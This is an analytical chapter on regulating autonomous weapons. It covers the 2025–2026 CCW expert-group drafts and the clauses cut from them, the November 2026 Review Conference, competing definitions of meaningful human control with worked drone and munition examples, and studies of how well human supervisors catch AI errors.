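Human rights law can require a wider investigation into deaths, though how far it applies to wars abroad is disputed. In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The strike killed civilians, including two sons of Abdul Hanan. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and had done so adequately. Hanan could challenge the quality of the investigation, but he had never had a chance to contest the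 colonel's belief about who was near the tankers.

With an autonomous weapon, investigators would also need to know what the sensors detected, which kinds of target the weapon was set to attack, and who chose where and for how long it would operate. To protect the people in the vehicle, however, the limits on the weapon have to work before it strikes.

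## Limits set before an attack: the 2026 text on autonomous weapons

Suppose an army sends a drone with six small missiles over a valley to destroy military trucks. The crew expects enemy jamming to cut the radio link soon after launch, so the drone will search for an hour and choose its targets on its own. Nobody will look at a particular truck before a missile hits it. Before launch, the commander still decides what counts as a target, where and for how long the drone may search, and how many missiles it may fire. She can also send it at dawn, before farmers drive to market.

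If she aimed one missile at a truck she could see, she would have to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions only to that attack. With the drone, she has to apply them to every attack it might make within the limits she set, without knowing which ones it will make. Even with a working radio link, she might have only seconds to notice a mistake and stop the attack.

### A rough estimate of wrongful attacks

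A simple formula shows what each limit does. Here a wrongful engagement is an attack on a civilian vehicle that the drone has mistaken for a military truck. The expected number is

*E* = *A* × *d* × *p*

where *A* is the area searched, *d* is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre and *p* is the chance that the drone misidentifies any one of them and attacks it. If the commander permits at most *N* engagements, the wrongful ones cannot exceed *N*.

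The following numbers are invented. The drone flies at 80 km/h and its sensors cover a strip 500 metres wide, so in one hour it searches 80 × 0.5 = 40 square kilometres. Each square kilometre contains 5 civilian vehicles, and the drone misidentifies 1% of them. On average, it would attack 40 × 5 × 0.01 = 2 civilian vehicles in that hour.

| Change to the mission | Calculation | Expected wrongful engagements |
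|---|---|---|
| None | 40 × 5 × 0.01 | 2 |
| Search for 30 minutes instead of an hour | 20 × 5 × 0.01 | 1 |
| Search an area with a tenth of the traffic | 40 × 0.5 × 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Attack only tanks, with an error rate of 0.1% | 40 × 5 × 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Permit one engagement instead of six | 2, capped at 1 | At most 1 |

The last row gives only an upper bound. If the errors are independent, the chance that the drone misidentifies at least one vehicle is about 1 − *e*⁻² = 86%, so with one permitted engagement, the expected number of mistaken engagements is about 0.86. That number is lower still if the drone finds a real military truck first.

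Unlike the other limits, the cap on engagements works even when the commander's estimates are badly wrong. If snow raised the error rate to 20%, the drone would misidentify about 40 civilian vehicles in an hour, or 20 in half an hour, and in either case it could fire all six missiles at civilians. With a cap of one engagement, it could make only one such attack. The cap also has a military disadvantage, because the drone may have to fly home with five missiles after destroying one truck. An army could also get around a per-drone cap by launching fifty drones.

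The estimate is least reliable when errors have a common cause. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21, gives the example of a system trained to recognise fighters with rifles. If the system instead learned to detect people holding anything long and thin, it may attack civilians with umbrellas or crutches. Its average error rate in tests on dry days would then be a poor guide to its error rate in the rain, when more people carry umbrellas.

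If the commander confines the drone to half the valley but lets it circle there for the full hour, the risk does not fall by half, because new vehicles keep driving in. The formula also counts vehicles rather than people, so an empty van and a full bus each count as one. It leaves out bystanders near real military trucks, although proportionality is largely about them.

### The measures in the drafts

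The expert group (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a "rolling text", a working draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025 follows what many states call a two-tier approach. It prohibits the use of weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and sets out measures for controlling the rest. Most of these measures are things states "should" do.

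The first measure is that states should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, and that a human should assess the legal obligations, particularly in light of how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The commander could use software to estimate the traffic in the valley, but she could not let it decide whether the attack was lawful. In a later draft, the chair changed the clause to refer more specifically to the personnel who exercise control over the weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that they may not be the same people as those in the wider chain of command. These personnel might include a specialist who programs the drone's target profile.

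The December draft also asked states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The estimate above uses these limits, most of which were not new. The group's 2023 report had already recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and Scharre (2023) concluded that United States policy does not allow the Pentagon to field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The December draft gave no figures, however, so an army could comply by limiting a search to an hour or to a month.

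A separate clause would have kept each weapon within a defined perimeter and allowed its use only against "military objects". A literal reading would prevent the commander from sending the drone after soldiers, although the clause's stated purpose was to protect civilians.

These limits have little effect if the weapon can change them. Under the December draft, it should not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Suppose the drone finds no trucks for half an hour and starts accepting weaker matches. If its error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the expected number of misidentified vehicles in a full hour rises from 2 to 10, and the estimate the commander relied on at launch no longer holds.

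States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a timer on the jammed drone would satisfy the clause even though nobody can recall the drone. The timer would end the search after an hour, but it would not stop a wrong attack after ten minutes.

The commander learns the weapon's error rate through testing. A drone trained only on summer images, for example, needs a test in winter conditions before it flies over snow. The December draft called for realistic simulations of the weapon's use in operational environments, but a later version omitted the word "realistic". According to the United Nations transcript, one delegation at the final session asked the group to restore the word because realistic simulations inform the judgement of the people who use the weapon.

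The remaining measures are meant to help people use this knowledge. They include training in the weapon's capabilities and limitations, instructions for commanders and operators, and understandable interfaces. States should also prevent and mitigate automation bias as much as possible. On this point the draft, though not binding, was more ambitious than the awareness clause in Article 14 of the AI Act.

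### What the group cut in September 2026

The chair circulated a new draft on 5 June 2026 and further suggestions on 11 August. When the final session opened on 31 August, he reminded delegations that they had the meeting room for only 30 more hours, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He presented a revised draft on 3 September, and the group adopted the 2026 elements text the next evening.

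The table compares the three versions, based mainly on Hankyoreh 21's comparison of the June draft with the adopted document.

| Clause | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Weapon sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Not included | Included | Dropped |
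| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Included | Included | Reportedly dropped |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Review of significant changes to existing weapons | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |

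The evidence conflicts on whether the adopted text kept a clause on mission parameters. The text still had one, paragraph 36D, a few hours before the adoption, when Türkiye put its understanding of it on record. Türkiye understood the clause to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a person had already authorised. The group may have removed the clause that evening, or kept a weaker version without the June requirement for a human to make or approve changes.

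The paragraph numbers support the report that the group dropped the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Legal reviews were in paragraph 38 of the 3 September draft, but Türkiye referred to them as paragraph 37 the next day, so an earlier paragraph had been removed. The ICRC (2026) had singled out this prohibition in its comments on the July draft.

Israel wanted the clause to drop the duty to anticipate the effects and mention only limiting them. Its delegation argued that the law of armed conflict requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make the use of a weapon unlawful merely because its user could not foresee the effects. It added that surprises are common in battle. The United States objected that the clause repeated another one, which allowed the use of autonomous weapons only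 in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the wording had been in the draft for a long time without objections and fully reflected existing law.

Israel has a point about the wording. Additional Protocol I prohibits means of combat whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires, and that provision does not mention anticipation. But the protocol's proportionality rule depends on the civilian harm an attacker expects, and a commander cannot estimate that if she has no idea how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a truck. The deleted clause required only as much anticipation as the law demanded "in the circumstances", not perfect foresight. The American objection is stronger legally, since the general rule still applies. But the deleted clause would have been more useful to a commander, because it made an unknown error rate a clear reason not to launch.

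The December draft required states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. The June draft added that the weapon's operation should be sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 2 September, Russia, India and Israel said it was unclear what terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" meant. The chair's revised draft the next day omitted "explainable" but kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable".

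According to the United Nations transcript, a delegate from the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed that nobody could achieve it, but maintained that a weapon still had to be predictable. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks, because people who understand how a system reaches its results can find and correct its biases.

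None of the four terms remains in the adopted text. The definitions largely resolved the complaint that the terms were unclear, but they did not specify how predictable a weapon must be. An error rate between 0.5% and 2% might be acceptable over open desert but far too uncertain near a town. According to the chair, the adopted text still requires that people *can* understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. He had explained on 3 September that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. Moon Ah-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who attended the session, told Hankyoreh 21 that the deletions weaken the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

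Removing the limit on the number of engagements is probably more serious for some weapons than for others. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it can attack only once whatever the text requires. A drone with many missiles, or a large group of munitions launched together, has no such low natural limit. The limits on target type, duration and area apparently remain, but they depend more on the commander's estimates than a limit on the number of engagements would.

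The chair himself removed the clause on manufacture and transfer. In the December draft, this was a clause against making, buying, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons, except for a minimum number that states could keep for training and developing countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil, Chile and others regretted the deletion, and Germany said it still considered the subject an integral part of future negotiations. Without the clause, the 2026 elements text restricts the use of such weapons but not their stockpiling.

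The clause on reviewing modifications also met opposition. The United States said it could not accept it, and Russia called it redundant. Britain pointed out that the draft required a review of whether the modification itself complied with the law, when the review should cover whether the modified weapon can be used lawfully. Brazil considered the paragraph absolutely central and mentioned an earlier American proposal as a possible compromise. The clause would have mattered for software, since an update can raise a drone's error rate without changing any of its parts. The general duty to review new weapons remains, and a state could treat a major update as creating a new weapon, but it could also decide that the update was too small to count.

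Russia also objected to the phrase "prohibited in all circumstances" and proposed that such weapons "must not be used". India supported removing "in all circumstances" but was flexible. Norway thought the two formulations meant more or less the same but wanted a clear prohibition, as did Austria, Switzerland, Cuba, Panama and Peru. Türkiye's statement the next day lists paragraphs 31 and 32 among those worded with "must", so Russia's proposal seems to have been accepted.

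Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that such wording reflects only the obligations each state already has. On this reading, the text would describe existing law and add few new demands. This reading is hard to rule out because the group adopted a set of elements without deciding whether they would ever become binding.

### "Human judgement" and "control"

One of the sharpest disputes was over whether to apply the word "human" to "control", which the United States and other states opposed. The December and June drafts required "human judgement and control", but the adopted text refers to "control and human judgement".

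Pakistan had explained the terms "human judgement" and "human control" in September 2025. Human judgement means answering the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Human control is the ability to put these judgements into effect, including the power to start an attack, stop one in progress, and change its method or target. Setting the area, duration and type of target in advance is also a form of control.

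A person can exercise judgement without having control, or the reverse. Suppose the commander correctly judges at dawn that an attack on the trucks would be lawful, and twenty minutes later a column of refugees enters the valley. If she can't recall the drone or rely on a limit that stops it, she no longer controls the attack, even though her judgement was sound. An operator with an effective stop button has a lot of control, but he exercises no judgement if he never asks whether the targets are lawful.

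The adjective in "human judgement and control" naturally applies to both nouns, but in "control and human judgement" it may apply only to "judgement". Pakistan and Portugal worried that the new word order would let states treat control as something a machine can provide without human involvement. For example, an army might argue that software that cancels a drone's attacks on vehicles with red crosses provides the control, and that the commander's judgement before launch provides the human element. Such software would be useful, but it would make the same mistakes as the drone if both relied on the same faulty sensor.

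Türkiye took the narrower view that the phrase creates no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Its concern about the word "control" is reasonable, since requiring someone to steer the weapon throughout would ban most autonomous weapons. But the old wording called only for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, and it expressly listed limits set before launch as a way to achieve them. Russia told the other states a week later that human control is important but that each state should choose its forms and methods.

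Other parts of the text may reduce the effect of the change. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, found that the draft of 3 September still recognised control as exercised by humans. That draft dropped the word "human" from the measure on the chain of command, but a later paragraph on accountability still referred to a "responsible chain of human command and control". A lawyer could use these passages to argue that "control" means human control throughout. An opponent could reply that the negotiators wrote "human" where they meant it, and that some of them had insisted on removing it elsewhere.

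The campaign also feared that the words "as feasible", which the chair had added to the paragraph on how people exercise judgement and control, would lead states to treat the measures as optional. Sri Lanka warned that the phrase could turn a legal duty into an operational preference and might excuse unmonitored attacks in intense fighting. In the valley, an army could argue that jamming made supervision infeasible, even though it knew about the jamming when it chose to launch.

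### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on further work. The chair called the text a "monumental result" at a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, also shows that states still disagreed widely about what to do with the text.

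Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the agreed elements. It argued that more talks without a clear aim would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Russia saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions or restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Britain and China supported a new mandate without calling for a binding treaty. Türkiye had already said that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument or serve as the basis for one.

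Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states during the final session to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. After the cuts, Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. In September 2025, Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and by September 2026 there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

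The Review Conference began on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but that the United States was among those opposing a specific mandate for such negotiations. The compromise gives states two years to "elaborate" an instrument without deciding whether it will be binding. By the end of 2028, they might have a new protocol to the CCW, a political declaration or no agreement.

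The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward because states can now begin drafting. Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Both reactions are understandable. The expert group's previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument, so drafting one is progress. But the CCW still works by consensus, and the governments that opposed clauses in September 2026 can oppose them again.

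States that want stronger rules could also turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a resolution. The Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (1 December 2025) affirms that both human rights law and the law of armed conflict apply to autonomous weapons. A majority there could start negotiations on a treaty without waiting for the United States or Russia. It could not make either country join, so the treaty might have clear limits on area, duration and engagements but bind few of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

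## Competing definitions of meaningful human control

The CCW's members have set themselves a 2028 deadline to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, but they still disagree about whether "control" has to mean control by a person. Four proposals define control more precisely. The Red Cross focuses mainly on what a weapon may attack, while campaigners for a treaty focus on what the operator knows and can still change. The United States relies on an approval procedure inside its defence department. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask whether a weapon's behaviour follows human reasons and whether some person understands it well enough to be responsible for it.

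### The Red Cross: two bans and strict limits

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025, starts from the problem that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to judge attacks in advance without knowing which ones the weapon will make. She gives it only a "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of tank, and it strikes whatever its sensors match to that profile. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when she activates the weapon.

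The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The user would need only "a reasonable degree of certainty" about the effects. The ICRC compares using an unpredictable weapon to "blind firing". The ban would probably cover weapons that keep learning after launch, and some swarms, in which many drones react to one another and the group behaves in ways nobody programmed. In June 2026 the ICRC (2026) expressed particular concern about non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input.

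It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A person's legal status can change within seconds and often depends on things that sensors cannot detect. A soldier who puts down his rifle to surrender may move much like one who is about to shoulder it. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he wants them for himself, but not if he is helping the enemy. Even the white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. An army that used large numbers of weapons unable to recognise surrender or serious wounds might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis.

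In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC added that police might use such weapons once they exist. Under human rights law, police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A weapon that fires when it detects a human shape cannot first try to talk to the person. The ICRC also warned that armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify these weapons. It therefore proposed banning their development as well as their use. The proposed ban covers any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", much like the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines.

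The ICRC would let all other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while it does so, and it could be carrying a family by the time a munition launched half an hour earlier reaches it. The ICRC would also limit the duration and area of use and the number of engagements, and would require effective supervision where feasible. It would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

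That last limit goes well beyond existing law, which permits some expected harm to civilians if it is not excessive. The ICRC argues that a user who does not know which target the weapon will strike cannot properly weigh the harm to civilians nearby. The limit would make the weapon less useful militarily, since a few civilian cars near a tank column could rule it out even if a commander could lawfully bomb the column.

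Under the ban on targeting people, a munition could kill a crew inside their tank, because its target profile describes the tank, but could not attack the same soldiers after they climbed out. This distinction is defensible, if odd, because soldiers who leave a burning tank may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also has a precedent in the law on mines, since many states agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines lawful. The ICRC wants states to act early, and attributes the success of the ban on blinding lasers partly to its adoption before any army had fielded them.

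### The campaigners: a general duty

Human Rights Watch and the other members of the campaign Stop Killer Robots would begin a treaty with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The campaign's *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) divided this control into three groups of components, which Human Rights Watch has also used in its proposals:

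- **Decisional:** the operator understands the surroundings and how the weapon works, including what it might identify as a target, and has enough time to deliberate.
- **Technological:** the weapon is predictable and reliable, gives the operator the relevant information and lets a person intervene after activation.
- **Operational:** there are limits on where and how long the weapon operates, and on the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force.

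None of these components is sufficient by itself, but they can partly compensate for one another. For example, a very small area of operation might make up for having little time to deliberate. This makes the approach flexible, but the proposal does not specify how much of one component makes up for a lack of another.

The treaty would also ban weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and it would set positive duties for other weapons. In practice this is close to the ICRC's proposal. The main difference is that the treaty's general duty applies to the use of force, whatever the technology. It could therefore cover decision-support software whose recommendations an officer approves in a few seconds, which the ICRC expressly excludes from its paper.

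Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warned in August that the CCW talks had come to focus on compliance with international law and might downplay the broader importance of human control. If a future weapon broke the law of armed conflict less often than soldiers do, a treaty concerned only with compliance would permit it, but the campaign would still require human control, partly for reasons of dignity.

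The campaign counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. It also points to a way around the consensus rule within the CCW. Under the CCW's Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if at least 65 parties agree, a negotiating conference must follow. This would prevent a few governments from blocking the start of negotiations, though they could still refuse to join the resulting protocol.

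Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published four days before the November conference, warned that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The International Committee of the Red Cross has adopted the campaigners' phrase too. During the conference, its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

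### The United States: judgement and senior approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, keeps the 2012 requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States told the CCW in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. It also said that judgement does not require manual control, and that a commander can exercise it by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

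The directive makes this somewhat more concrete by requiring the department to test each weapon under realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also lists adequate training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

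Many autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development. Before the armed forces field it, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment must approve it again. If the department substantially changes the algorithms, targets or operating environment so that the weapon no longer fits the original approval, it needs both approvals again.

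In September 2026 the American delegation rejected a CCW clause on reviewing modified weapons, although the US defense department already had this stricter rule. One plausible reason is that the United States can waive or rewrite its own policy without other countries' agreement.

The exemptions from the senior review cover weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption for supervised defence applies only to "materiel targets", meaning objects, so an automatic gun that selected people at a base's perimeter would need the review. Officials could still approve such a gun, which the Red Cross would ban. The directive does not apply to mines.

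Breaking Defense reported after the 2023 revision that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". It also discussed an official statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the department had granted waivers. Congress has since required the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give its rationale and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

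The directive may have changed, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as the centre of an argument in Washington about whether military AI has adequate safeguards. Supporters of faster approval can argue that an enemy will not wait for two rounds of signatures, and the president's memorandum was meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, replied in a letter to the defense secretary that rushed testing could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing an incident to make an ally close its bases to American forces.

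Some members of Congress want to put safeguards into law, where a presidential memorandum could not remove them. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by Senators Coons and Reed, would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

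### The philosophers: tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people have the kind of control that matters for responsibility when their actions come from a decision-making process that is their own and that responds to reasons. The paper extends this idea to people and machines acting together, and proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

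**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Engineers can test this by changing the reasons and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. Suppose a commander wants a munition to destroy an army truck. In a simulation, the engineers put wounded soldiers in the truck, stop a school bus beside it, or have the driver get out and surrender. Each change gives the commander a strong reason not to attack. If the munition attacks anyway, and nobody can stop it, it does not track that reason.

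**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs, programs, deploys or operates the system can understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The person need not be in charge at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to anything when he hits a pedestrian, but he is responsible because he decided to drink before driving.

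To test tracing, an investigator would question the people involved. Suppose the programmer knows that the munition often mistakes tractors for trucks, but does not know where the army will use it. The commander knows that the valley where she will use it is full of tractors, but believes it rarely makes mistakes. The army has all the necessary knowledge, but no single person can put it together, so tracing fails. The army could fix this by giving the commander the test results and teaching her what they mean.

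Under the tracking condition, a munition that can recognise surrender and hold its fire may be under more human control than a simpler one that a tired operator steers by remote control. The campaigners would probably resist this conclusion, because it makes the operator's own intervention less important. The condition also leaves open whose reasons count. The commander may want the truck destroyed even at great risk to bystanders, while the law protects them. The philosophers answer that the *relevant moral* reasons count, but people disagree about these too, and no weapon could respond to all of them. A regulator would still have to choose which reasons count and how well a weapon must respond to them.

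### Three weapons under four proposals

A ship's gun, a loitering munition and a drone with automatic final guidance show where the proposals differ in practice. The table applies the 2023 version of the American directive.

| Proposal | Ship's gun in automatic mode against missiles | Munition loitering over a road for an hour | Drone that finishes its attack alone after a person picks the target |
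|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Allowed if no civilians are present and the crew can intervene | Not allowed while civilians use the road | Outside the proposed rules if it only follows the chosen target |
| Campaigners | Probably allowed | Probably not allowed | Probably allowed if the operator had time to check the target |
| United States | Allowed without senior review | Allowed after senior review or a waiver | Allowed without senior review |
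| Tracking and tracing | Usually meets both | Probably fails tracking; may meet tracing | Meets both only if little changes after the choice and the operator understands the drone |

The ship's gun is the easiest case. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 6 kilometres in 20 seconds, so the crew has little time to consider each shot. The captain makes the important decision earlier, when she switches the gun to automatic mode. The gun's targets are missiles, which are military by nature, and it protects only a small area around the ship. Under the campaigners' proposal, these limits on target and area can plausibly make up for the lack of time to deliberate.

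Even this weapon can fail to track human reasons. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of radar decoys. The automatic gun on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the battleship. Nobody had any reason to shoot at the chaff, but the gun could not distinguish it from a threat. The same weakness would be much more dangerous near civilian aircraft, which is a good argument for the Red Cross's limit on where such guns may operate.

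The proposals differ most on the loitering munition. Suppose 200 vehicles an hour use the road. The commander might study the traffic at launch, but almost none of the vehicles she sees will still be there when the munition strikes 50 minutes later. The Red Cross would rule out the attack because of the civilian traffic, even if the target profile described only tanks. It would also object to a profile for pick-up trucks, even on an empty road, because such trucks are not military by nature. The campaigners would focus on the long delay and on whether anyone could still call the munition back.

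The American procedure could allow the same attack. Three senior officials would approve the type of weapon, probably years before anyone chose this road, so the commander would have to judge whether this use was lawful. If she understood the munition's error rate and the traffic, the tracing condition could be met. The tracking condition would still not be met if the munition could not respond to a bus that stopped beside its target, so it could be clear who was to blame even though nobody could have stopped the attack.

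Human control over the drone depends on how the person picks the target and how reliably the drone follows it. Suppose an operator selects a truck on her screen, and jamming cuts the link when the drone is 500 metres away. At 25 metres per second, the drone needs another 20 seconds to reach the truck. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second could cover 30 metres in that time and be next to the truck when the drone hits. This risk is real, but much smaller than that posed by an hour of unknown traffic.

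The ICRC and the United States both treat this kind of weapon more leniently because a person has selected the target. But if the truck passes under trees and the drone locks on to a similar truck on the other side, the drone has selected the target, whatever its designers intended. Tests of the drone should therefore measure how often it switches targets by mistake.

A person's selection of a target can also be as hasty as the approvals that the 2026 elements text allows. An operator who taps a software-drawn box around a vehicle after two seconds has still selected a target, so the drone remains outside the Red Cross's proposed rules and exempt from the American senior review. The campaigners' components address this problem more directly because they cover whether the operator understood the situation and had time to think.

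### Is the phrase too vague to regulate?

Critics of "meaningful human control" object that the phrase doesn't tell a commander what she must do. Under the same treaty, one state could ban munitions that loiter for an hour while another deployed them, arguing that its commanders controlled the weapons by choosing the road where they operated. The vagueness would be a particular problem for engineers, who need to know the requirements years before anyone uses the weapon.

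Defenders reply, as UNIDIR did, that the law of armed conflict already relies on open terms. Proportionality has no fixed formula, but military lawyers apply it when they plan attacks, and courts can apply it too. In its *Galić* judgment of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

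States even disagree about which military advantage to weigh against civilian harm. Several, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that they count the advantage of the attack as a whole, not just of its parts. Suppose a drone destroys six radars, and the strike on the last one is expected to kill ten civilians. Ten deaths might seem excessive for one radar but not for disabling an entire air-defence system. The ICRC accepts this broader comparison only where the strikes are really part of one attack and that attack has defined limits. States have kept the proportionality rule despite this serious disagreement.

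The comparison with proportionality is helpful but incomplete. Although "excessive" is vague, the proportionality rule requires a commander to compare expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, and "meaningful" comes with no such comparison. A treaty that contained only the general duty would probably let each state continue as before. The campaigners' components supply much of what is missing by focusing on the operator's understanding, the time available and the power to intervene. Specific bans and limits of the kind the Red Cross proposes would help further, with the general duty covering weapons that nobody foresaw.

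The American directive's term "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", so vagueness is also a poor reason to prefer the American wording. The directive is easier to apply mainly because it specifies which officials must approve a weapon and when they must do so. A treaty could similarly require each state to name the person who authorises an autonomous attack and to record the time, area and target profile that person approved.

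The Red Cross and the United States describe their rules clearly enough to show that the rules lead to different results for the munition over the road, so better drafting would not settle that case. A state that wants to use such munitions would object to a precise ban at least as strongly as to a vague one.

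## What studies show about human supervisors

Most of the rules described so far depend on a person noticing that the machine is wrong. For example, a case handler has to notice that the software counted a partner who moved out in March, or an officer has to notice that the "truck" on her screen is a tractor. Researchers have tested this ability in well over a hundred experiments since 2020. In most of them, participants received advice from software and made the final decision themselves.

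To tell whether the person helps, researchers need results on the same task from people alone, from the machine alone and from both together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had all three. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

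This average combines two opposite patterns. In one set of experiments, people used AI advice to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds. The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, but people's accuracy differed between them.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Adding people to the AI reduced the number of correct answers by 40 in every 1,000 on the hotel reviews, but increased it by 170 on the birds. The same pattern held across the whole collection: the combination beat both people and AI where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and fell well short of the AI where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

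This is a problem for oversight law, because a human overseer seems to help most when the software is worse than she is, and employers have less reason to buy such software. But average accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, while Article 14 of the AI Act is about harm. A supervisor who wrongly changes a few routine answers may still be worth having if she stops a rare mistake that would make a family lose its home.

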